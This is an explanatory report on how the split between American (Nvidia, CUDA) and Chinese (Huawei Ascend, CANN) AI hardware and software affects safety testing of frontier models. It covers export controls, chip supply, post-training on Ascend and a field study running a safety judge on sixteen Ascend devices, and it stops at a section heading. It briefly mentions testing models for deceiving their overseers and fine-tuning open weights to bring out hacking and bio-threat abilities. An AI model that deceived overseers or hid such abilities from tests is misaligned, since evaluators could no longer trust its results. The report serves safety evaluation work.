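# How the US–China split in AI chips and software affects safety evaluation of frontier models

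## What is splitting apart, and which parts of it does a safety evaluation touch?

The United States and China, the leading developers of advanced AI, increasingly build and run it on different chips and software. American companies mostly use Nvidia's chips and the software that comes with them. US export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China, and Chinese companies rely more and more on domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. This separation is usually called *decoupling*, meaning that each side comes to depend less on the other's chips, software and models. Companies and government institutes in both countries test their most advanced ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee them. How much decoupling hinders a test depends on which chips and software the test uses.

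### The layers of the stack

Engineers call the layers needed to run a model a *stack*. The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip built to multiply large matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia's H200 and B200 are typical American accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend 910 is the Chinese one that comes up most often here. Large models need several accelerators at once. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a 540-gigabyte model spread over sixteen Ascend 910s.

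Programs use the chip through low-level software, which is CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's. An *operator* is a basic computation, such as a matrix multiplication, and a *kernel* is the chip-specific code that carries it out. The same operator therefore has different kernels for Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910. CANN also includes a compiler and a library that lets several chips combine their partial results.

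The next layer up is the framework, in which researchers write and train models, and here the split is only partial. PyTorch is the standard framework in the United States, and the Chinese stack includes it too. Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, but an add-on called torch_npu passes PyTorch's operators to CANN's kernels. vLLM's Ascend plugin, for example, requires both CANN 8.5.0 and PyTorch 2.9.0.

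The serving engine loads a model onto the accelerators and answers requests. vLLM is a common open-source engine, and vLLM-Ascend is its version for Huawei's chips. Each type of chip needed its own worker and attention code, which ended up scattered through the project and took a lot of work to maintain (vLLM, 2025). From December 2024, the vLLM community and the Ascend team therefore worked out a plugin interface for the chip-specific parts. But according to Yu, the plugin replaces large parts of the original engine and only partly matches the CUDA version's features.

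The next part is the model itself, which consists of billions of trained numbers called weights. *Precision* is the number of bits used to store each number. BF16 uses 16 bits; W8A8 uses 8 for each weight and 8 for each activation, an intermediate value that the model computes as it runs. Converting a model to lower precision, called *quantization*, saves memory. The leading Chinese developers mostly release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American developers mostly keep their best weights private and sell access over the web. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) draws the same contrast.

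For testing, the top layer is the evaluation harness, the software that sends test items to a model, records the answers and scores them. The main Western example is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed and the US government's evaluator also uses. A Chinese counterpart is AISBench, which extends the older Chinese harness OpenCompass.

### Four kinds of separation

"Decoupling" covers several changes that can happen separately. A 2025 guest essay for the Internet Governance Project, by two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, divides it into declining collaboration, declining dependence and diverging technical paths. That division works well for trade and research policy. A different one is more useful for safety testing, because each of its parts has a different remedy.

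The split in chips means that an evaluator cannot buy or rent the hardware a model normally runs on. The split in software means that code for one chip does not work on the other until somebody ports it. Access to models is split when a developer withholds its weights, blocks users in the other country, or is banned, as when the University System of Georgia put DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications. The split between institutions means that evaluators in the two countries do not meet, share methods or trust each other's results. Engineers can write a missing kernel, but only a company or a government can decide to release withheld weights.

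Two recent tests worked across the split in chips, and neither depended on the two governments talking. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models and part of the standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud (CAISI, 2026). The split in chips made no difference because DeepSeek had published the weights. In Yu's study, a Chinese model running on an Ascend machine graded twenty models' answers to questions about values and safety, including answers from the US models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only text had to pass from one stack to the other.

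### What a safety evaluation is

There is little disagreement about the basic vocabulary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, defines safety evaluation as assessing the capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts of a model or system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses similar terms, describing benchmarks (standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks), evaluations of harmful capabilities, and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weak points. It also notes that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such results.

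*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, points out that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A shallow test therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. The stack matters here because it affects how deeply a model can be tested.

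Evaluators classify the depth of an evaluation by their access to the model. In a *black-box* evaluation they send inputs and read outputs, while in a *white-box* evaluation they can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that white-box access lets evaluators run stronger attacks and understand more fully what the model is doing. Four kinds of test cover most of what matters for this report.

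Question-and-answer tests are the simplest evaluations. A standard example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *Safactory* (2026) sorts safety evaluation into five levels of depth and puts most existing infrastructure, including OpenCompass, at the lowest level, where each item is one fixed question. AISBench grew out of OpenCompass, and its introduction also lists question-answering and reasoning sets.

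In an agentic test the model works through many steps with tools. CAISI's hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on 285 difficult security challenges. The model runs inside Inspect's agent program, which executes the commands that the model writes and returns the results, within a budget of a million weighted tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

A third kind of test comes after *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, and anyone who downloads open weights can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this on its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with web browsing, at biological threat tasks.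 The trained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

In white-box tests, evaluators work with the model's internals. For example, they might read the activations for signs that the model represents its own answer as a lie, or alter them to bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reviews evidence that such methods find dangerous capabilities that input-output testing misses entirely. It also describes a middle level, *grey-box* access, in which evaluators see part of the internals and can fine-tune the model on their own data.

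| Kind of test | What the evaluator needs | Harness | Serving engine | Framework | Kernels and chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer | Text in, text out | Yes | Through a web endpoint | Only if the evaluator hosts the model | Only if the evaluator hosts the model |
| Agentic | Text, tool calls, a sandbox | Yes, plus the agent program | Through a web endpoint, over long sessions | Only if the evaluator hosts the model | Only if the evaluator hosts the model |
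| After fine-tuning | Weights, or a training service | Yes | Yes, to run the retrained model | Yes | Yes, including kernels for training |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients | Yes, with special loaders | Often bypassed | Yes | Yes |

The top half of the table relies on a request format that OpenAI introduced and most serving engines accept. UK AISI's *Model Providers*, part of Inspect's manual, says that the harness can use any endpoint compatible with this format and has built-in support for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. AISBench uses the same format, according to MindSpore's documentation. A harness that only exchanges text with such an endpoint works regardless of the chip behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists not depending on a system's inner workings as an advantage of black-box audits, and adds that their results are sure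 to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true of the system the auditor queried, but the same weights may behave differently on somebody else's stack.

Someone also has to set up the endpoint before testing can start. vLLM's *Using AISBench* begins with a container that needs a list of Ascend device files. Some harnesses don't need an endpoint. In Huawei Cloud's *推理精度测试* (2024), a guide to accuracy testing, OpenCompass queries a running vLLM service, but lm-eval runs offline without one. In that offline mode, even a simple question-and-answer test directly involves the framework and the chip.

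Fine-tuning and white-box work normally depend on the evaluator's own chips and low-level software. Inspect, for example, can record a model's activations, but it does so by loading the weights through PyTorch, and it automatically picks the CUDA device where there is one. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can instead offer white-box tools over a web interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. The developer's engineers, who already have a working stack, then do the low-level work, so the evaluator's chips no longer matter, but the evaluator has to trust what the interface returns.

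### One question, from harness to chip and back

To put a GPQA-Diamond question to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the evaluation harness adds instructions and settings, such as the maximum answer length, and sends everything to the endpoint. Up to this point, an American and a Chinese stack can receive exactly the same bytes.

The serving engine puts the text into the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), cuts it into tokens and batches it with other requests. Even at this stage, two engines may use different templates, or one may ignore an option that the other applies. Yu saw the Ascend platform silently override some of a speed-up feature's settings. The weights may also be in BF16 on one engine and W8A8 on the other.

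Next, the framework goes through the model's layers and runs a kernel for each operator. Kernels for different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the results slightly. Bugs can cause much larger changes. When Yu split a model into two consecutive stages on different chips, a fault in the plugin corrupted the output without any error message.

The model outputs a score for every possible next token. The engine picks one, appends it and repeats the process, perhaps thousands of times if the model reasons at length before it answers, so an early difference can grow over many steps. When the text is complete, it returns to the harness, which extracts the chosen letter and marks it. Open-ended answers often go to a second model for grading, which has its own stack.

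Many differences along this route have nothing to do with the chip. In one of Yu's runs on Ascend, a model that reasons before it answers scored worse because the test protocol allowed it only four tokens. Anyone comparing that score with one from an Nvidia machine might well have blamed the Huawei chip. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, which it attributes to its prompts, agent program and token budget.

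The usual precaution is an *anchor benchmark*, a test with a known score that evaluators run first to check the set-up. CAISI used GPQA-Diamond this way and reproduced DeepSeek's own figure. The check is sensible, but a match on short questions is weak evidence that the set-up also works for a hacking task that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Documentation also helps. The Singapore Consensus recommends recording the system version, the environment, the task and how evaluators drew out the model's abilities. It does not name the chip, the kernel library or the precision, though "system version" may be meant to cover them.

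### Two views of the obstacle

One view is that separate stacks make shared evaluation impractical, and Yu's experience supports it. With every new version, engineers must patch, tune and validate the whole set-up again, work he calls a "portability tax". The Manchester essay also predicts that diverging paths will lead to distinct technical standards, but it argues that language models need far less universal compatibility than operating systems or networks do.

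The other view is that the real obstacles are access and trust. Outside evaluators get little access even when they are on the same side of the split as the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Getting access is even harder between rivals. Werbach thinks cooperation on assessing AI systems would be largely technical, but notes that many dangerous abilities, such as finding new ways to break into computers, have military or intelligence value that neither country is likely to give up.

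If the separate chip and software stacks are the problem, difficulty should depend on which layers a test uses. Quizzes should transfer well between stacks, and fine-tuning and white-box tests badly, even for models with public weights. If access and trust are the problem, difficulty should depend on who owns the model. Evaluators in either country should be able to test open-weight models to any depth, but closed models only as far as their developers allow. CAISI's test of DeepSeek seems to support the second view, but CAISI could run the Chinese weights on Nvidia chips without using CANN. An evaluator in China who has only Ascend machines does not have that option.

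## How far have the American and Chinese AI stacks separated?

Whether an evaluator in China has only Huawei's Ascend machines depends on what the US and Chinese governments allow and how many chips Huawei can make. Both changed considerably during 2026. By December, DeepSeek was serving customers on Huawei chips, but the leading Chinese developers still seemed to do their most important training on Nvidia chips.

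### Export controls, import controls and what is in force now

The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded with weaker chips it could still sell there. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on one of these, the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). When the government later required export licences for another, the H20, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory.

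US policy then loosened for a while. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing export applications case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

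Few of the AI chips approved for export to China shipped at first. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, describes export records from December 2025 to May 2026 whose entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

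H200s need a Chinese import licence as well as an American export licence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China, which decides on imports case by case, let limited numbers of the chips through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of those must stay outside the mainland. Beijing also presses companies to buy domestic chips.

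Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. Reuters notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The day before, the Commerce Department had acted against another route, renting American chips in data centres abroad. Its new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where the rule applies to data centres that host advanced chips for Chinese users.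 The rule took effect on 19 November.

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company needs an American export licence and a Chinese import licence to buy H200s, and Nvidia has said it is not shipping them to China. Renting chips in any of the five countries now depends on a licence too, although existing data centres have until about mid-February to get one.

Each country also wants the rest of the world to build on its stack. A US executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete American AI packages, from chips to models. Huawei planned to sell AI chips worldwide, but Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company postponed this in September because it could not meet demand in China.

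### China's chips and how many there are

Huawei currently makes three relevant accelerators: the 910C, its best chip in 2025, and two versions of the newer 950, which have the same computing silicon but different memory. The research group Epoch AI compiled most of the figures below. The 910C's speed comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Epoch's Cottier and Bye (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in 8 or 4 bits.

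| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | About 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 petaflops in FP4 | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB (96 GB in one variant) | 4 TB/s | 2 petaflops in FP4, 1 in FP8 | 320,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Roughly twice the 950DT's | 8 TB/s | 13.5 petaflops in FP4 | 5.9 million Nvidia chips of all types |

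The bandwidth column shows why Huawei's chips do much better at some jobs than at others. To write an answer, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so bandwidth often limits its speed. Training and reading long prompts depend more on arithmetic speed. A B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth but nearly seven times its peak arithmetic speed. Huawei makes up some of the difference by joining chips into very large units. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack.

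An evaluator who records only "Ascend 950PR" hasn't fully identified the chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950 with different core counts, memory and cache sizes, because only a fraction of the parts meet the target specification and Huawei sells the weaker ones in other combinations.

Supply is the bigger problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The other Chinese makers are much smaller. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000 accelerators,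 less than a fifth of Huawei's output.

These smaller makers matter for testing because their chips use different software and number formats from Huawei's and from one another's. Cunningham expects China to use these chips for evaluations, experiments and fine-tuning, so that the large Ascend clusters stay free for training. If he is right, a Chinese evaluator may have to work with a third or fourth stack that gets even less engineering attention than Huawei's.

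Cottier and Bye's study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of the shortage on one large site. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and used its capacity to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. But even at the top of that range, one of China's largest AI data centres would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

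Safety tests need far less than this. Yu ran a very large model on sixteen Ascend 910s, a tiny fraction of what Horinger holds. A national chip shortage affects evaluators mainly through price and priority, because every hour of testing uses chips that could be serving paying customers.

### Running finished models

The Chinese stack has come furthest in inference, which means running a trained model. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Hours later, Huawei engineers announced on a livestream that the model already ran on their whole line of linked Ascend systems. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, attribute this to close work between the companies before the release. But DeepSeek warned that V4 would have throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large 950PR systems in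 quantity, so the software was ready before there were enough chips to run it on.

DeepSeek has since put a lot of engineering work into Huawei's platform. On 30 September it released Ascend support for five of its own low-level software projects, including libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company also published the production code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a newer and lighter model, on Ascend chips.

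The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's figures from live operation on the 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,440 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and output then arrived at 137.9 tokens per second. Much of the short wait comes from caching, because the servers already held 97.2% of the input from earlier requests and had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per prompt on average. A test that sends hundreds of unrelated long documents would run much more slowly. An agentic test would run faster than that, because every step resends the same growing transcript.

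DeepSeek also said, as quoted in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, that the Ascend machines had carried large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash, but it did not say what share of its total traffic this was. Cunningham's independent estimate makes the statement believable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said in a leaked investor meeting that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that such a fleet, running mostly the Flash version of V4, could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day, while demand for DeepSeek's paid services was around 3–10 trillion.

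Assessments of Huawei's software differ. Epoch AI calls CANN "far less mature" than CUDA, while Shan and Patel consider the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Both can be true, depending on who uses it. DeepSeek has spent months tuning its own models for Ascend with Huawei's help. An outside evaluator running a model that nobody has tuned for Ascend is in a situation closer to Yu's and may run into the same silent faults.

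DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, a format that the older 910C does not support natively, though the 950 series does. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has therefore run its models on the 910C by converting them to INT8, a different 8-bit format. A test on the 910C may thus use a slightly different version of a model than a test on an Nvidia chip.

### Post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the initial large training run, including teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

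In mid-2026 a group that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The group said it had updated every weight in the model, which is much harder than training a small add-on. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* called this a genuine result for the platform, but criticized the announcement for omitting benchmarks, running time, efficiency figures and any comparison with Nvidia.

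*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July technical report from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of Huawei's partners in the announcement, fills some of these gaps. It describes full post-training of the same model on the same type of chip. Its main efficiency figure is a model FLOPs utilisation of 34.22%, meaning that about a third of the chips' theoretical arithmetic went into useful work on the model. This is 2.93 times the 11.67% reached on Ascend by the open-source training recipe the team started from. Both figures are for Ascend chips and are percentages of the chip's own peak, so a faster Nvidia chip with the same utilisation would still finish much sooner.

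The team measured that communication between chips took up 52.2% of the time. During computing, ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix units busy 85–95% of the time. V4's *sparse attention*, which saves work on long texts by processing only part of them, used the chip less efficiently. The kernel for its training step took 16.86% of computing time, more than any other, but the arithmetic units it used were active for only about a tenth of that. Most of the kernel's time went into moving data.

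Standard operators already run well on Ascend, but the new parts of a model are harder to run well. This complicates work for safety evaluators, who mostly want to test the newest models. To speed up the kernels for these new parts, the Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites the code, checks that the results are still correct, measures the speed and keeps each improvement.

The team also reported that training V4-Pro on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, raised its average benchmark score from 70.16% to 77.33%. The training therefore worked, at least in a field where a program can check the answers.

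How much this shows about Huawei's Ascend chips depends on the kind of post-training. Cunningham points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers and scoring them, which is close to inference and suits the chips. Supervised fine-tuning and further training of the full model are harder because all the chips must exchange updates at every step. The Shenzhen team did the harder kind, but Tom's Hardware notes that post-training is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch, so success at it is only weak evidence that the chips can do the larger job.

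Post-training matters most for safety testing, though, because fine-tuning a model to look for dangerous abilities requires much the same infrastructure with different training data. A Chinese team with about a thousand 910Cs and engineers who can write kernels could now fine-tune one of the largest open-weight models this way. Few evaluators have either, and most would have to settle for training a small add-on to the model or testing a smaller one.

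### Training from scratch

Nvidia's lead is greatest in pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about three times the throughput of a 950DT in inference, but eight to ten times in frontier training. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run of its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN.

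The best evidence on the other side comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It reported training LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without returning to an earlier saved version. About 48 billion parameters are active for each token, so training on 35 trillion tokens at six operations per active parameter per token would take roughly 10²⁵ operations, which is large but plausible for such a cluster. Cunningham judges the account technically feasible, but notes that Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips, and that the model ranks below the leading ones.

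Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but no public evidence shows that it used them for pre-training. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot AI still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

Evaluators rarely need to pre-train models, so this gap does little direct harm to testing. It may even help American evaluators for now, because a developer that trains on Nvidia chips has to write working CUDA code for its model. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027. If DeepSeek ever stops maintaining the CUDA version, people who test its models on Nvidia chips will have to port the code themselves.

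### Nvidia chips still in use

Chinese developers get Nvidia computing power in several ways, most of which don't appear in the official export figures. Some companies still own chips they bought before the rules tightened, or bought chips under the recent licences, and others got theirs from smugglers. Parekh, summarising reports by The Information, writes that the US cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, and that renting chips abroad then became the more popular way to get access to Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200.

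Moonshot accessed the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3, its 2026 model. It has now dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

How quickly this supply runs out depends on decisions that governments and companies could still reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The licences in the congressional records covered less than a third of that number. For now, many Chinese organisations probably have both Ascend and Nvidia machines, so an evaluator there may be able to check an Ascend result against an Nvidia one, though this will get harder as the Nvidia chips age.

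### Layer by layer

American and Chinese AI chips are separate designs, but Huawei's Ascend has relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found computing silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of these parts in 2026, after which it will depend much more on Chinese suppliers and smuggled parts.

Low-level software is the most clearly divided layer, and DeepSeek now maintains separate Ascend versions of several of its libraries. Some tools support both American and Chinese chips. DeepSeek's September release added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that comes from a separate open-source project, so programmers can use it for both. But a shared language does not guarantee good performance. The Shenzhen team found that kernels generated from Triton, another such language,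 gave correct results on Ascend but used the hardware poorly, so it rewrote them in Huawei's own language.

The American and Chinese stacks still share PyTorch. Parts of the Shenzhen team's version of V4-Pro were written in ordinary PyTorch and ran on Ascend without special adaptation, though slowly. PyTorch broke them into long chains of tiny operations, which helps explain why a single training step involved 206,503 kernel launches. Evaluators can tolerate this slowness, since a slow test still produces a result.

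vLLM runs on both the American and Chinese stacks, but they share less serving software than this suggests. DeepSeek's December release is for its own engine, DeepInfer, so someone who tests V4.1 Flash with vLLM on an Ascend machine is not using the software that DeepSeek uses to serve its customers. Testers can now download the production code and compare the two, if they can get a suitable 950DT system.

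Open weights are the most widely shared part of the stack. Jin and colleagues found that developers in both countries adopt each other's open models, and that researchers at American and Chinese institutions use Chinese models at similar rates. Company researchers show only a modest preference for models from their own country. US patents, however, almost never mention Chinese models, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to legal caution. They also found that Chinese developers copied open-source language-model projects more often around major US policy events, while the rise among American developers was much smaller. This timing is consistent with export controls having pushed China towards open models, but doesn't prove that they did.

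Closed American models are moving the other way. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked much harder to stop *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Chinese researchers told The Information that the companies' latest models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. If so, a Chinese evaluator whose account raises suspicion could be testing a weaker model than other customers get, whatever chips the evaluator uses.

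## What does it take to run a safety evaluation on Chinese chips?

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can test it without an account with the developer, but needs hardware and software that can run the model. Setting this up on Huawei's Ascend chips is fairly easy for small models with a standard design. The newest and largest models take much more engineering, and some of the faults that arise in the process are easy to miss.

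### From PyTorch to an Ascend chip

To set up an Ascend machine, the user first installs Huawei's driver and CANN. The user then installs the CPU version of PyTorch and finally the add-on torch_npu, according to the installation notes in PyPI's *torch-npu*. Standard PyTorch doesn't support Ascend chips on its own, so the add-on registers the chip as a new device called "npu". Programs use that name where they would otherwise use "cuda".

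When a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch looks up the CANN kernel that torch_npu has registered for that operator on the device that holds the data. CANN's runtime reserves memory and starts the kernel. Each core of the chip has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler element-by-element arithmetic, and an engine that moves data to and from memory.

*MindVL* (2025) shows that most parts of CUDA have a counterpart in CANN, from the driver up to the library of ready-made operators. The code is still not interchangeable, and the software versions have to be compatible with each other. The July 2026 release candidate of vLLM-Ascend requires CANN 9.0.1 and PyTorch 2.10.0, according to vLLM's *Release Notes* (2026), while PyPI's example pairs CANN 9.1.0 with PyTorch 2.12.0. An evaluator who installs the latest version of everything may end up with versions that don't work together.

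The serving engine, vLLM, also substitutes code depending on the chip. Shen, who writes a technical blog about vLLM, explains that the engine defines many of its operators as Python classes with several versions inside. When a model calls one of these operators, vLLM checks which chip it is running on and picks the Nvidia version, the AMD version or one from an outside plugin. If the custom operator is off, vLLM uses a plain PyTorch version. vLLM-Ascend also has its own attention code and definitions of some models. The command that starts a model can therefore look almost the same on both stacks even though much of the code it runs is different.

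When an operator is missing, plain PyTorch often still runs, but more slowly, as torch_npu prints a warning and moves the work to the machine's CPU. In other cases the program stops. A troubleshooting page from Huawei Cloud shows a call to a least-squares solver that triggers the warning and then crashes while torch_npu copies the data. The page advises users to ignore a warning that comes without a crash unless speed matters, and otherwise to find a substitute function. The error log dates from November 2024, so this operator may work by now. But safety researchers use least squares, for example to fit a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts something about a model from its activations.

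MindStudio, the documentation for Huawei's developer tools, gives an example of how much poor coverage can slow a computation. In an old version of CANN, the operator that finds the smallest value in a table ran on the device's auxiliary processor and took 2.603 milliseconds. The next version ran it on the main cores in 0.224 milliseconds, almost twelve times faster. In the serving engine, however, Yu found that gaps in coverage usually caused crashes rather than delays.

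### A safety judge on sixteen Ascend chips

In a field study published in July 2026, Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two jobs on one machine with sixteen Ascend 910 devices of 64 GB each.

One job was to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models, as the safety judge for twenty models. For each answer, the judge applied a weighted list of criteria written for that question, subtracted points for general faults, and returned its verdict in a fixed format with a final score. Each model had tens of thousands of prompts. Yu ran two copies of a W8A8 version of the judge, each taking up about 300 GB and split across eight of the sixteen devices.

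The other job used a medical model that reads images. It joined the language part of V4-Flash to the vision part of Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, and took up 540 GB in BF16. Eight devices could not hold that much, and the software could not split a layer across more than eight, so Yu put the model's earlier layers on eight devices and its later layers on the other eight, an arrangement called *pipeline parallelism*.

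Getting both jobs to work took twelve patches to the plugin's source code. Yu doesn't count them by job, but describes five. Four of these fixed problems that arose only with images or with the pipeline:

- The plugin crashed when a device looked up a weight that belonged to the other half of the model.
- Both halves tried to insert the image data, which only the first half should do.
- A buffer between the halves was too small for real prompts.
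- The plugin reserved memory for V4's sparse attention only when it recognised the text-only model, so the image model crashed on its first real request.

The fifth patch fixed an inconsistency in a trial run that measures memory use. Yu writes that both jobs needed patches, but the safety judge probably needed far fewer than twelve, because it used neither images nor a pipeline.

Yu also gave up several features that save time. For the image model, he turned off two ways of sharing work between devices because they conflicted with the image data. He also ran its operators one at a time instead of having the software record them as a *graph*, a fixed sequence that the chip can replay quickly. The judge did use graphs, though the engine displayed a warning that this was experimental and could exhaust memory or hang. Yu tried *speculative decoding* on the judge, in which a small add-on predicts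 the next token and the main model checks it, but he concluded that the safest set-up left it off.

Even then, devices stopped from time to time under sustained load, with an error about an instruction that pointed outside their memory. Yu could not trace the cause, which lay inside compiled kernels. He added a watchdog program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Each restart took several minutes. A question-and-answer test can resend the lost questions, but an agentic test can continue only if the harness has kept the whole transcript and the sandbox is still in the same state.

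The judge worked fastest with about four streams of requests. At six, dozens of requests were waiting, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed, and more verdicts timed out or came back in an unreadable format. Missing verdicts can distort a safety score. If the harness drops answers whose verdicts time out, and long answers time out more often, the average underrepresents long answers. Evaluators should publish the number of missing verdicts next to the score.

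As a final check, Yu tested the image model on two sets of exam questions with pictures. It scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on the harder MMMU-Pro, matching or beating reference scores from the model's original framework. Yu treats this as evidence that both jobs ran correctly, but the check covered only the image model. He does not report comparing the safety judge's verdicts with the same judge's verdicts on another stack. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that the scores for the twenty models are right, though they may well be.

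### A fault without an error message

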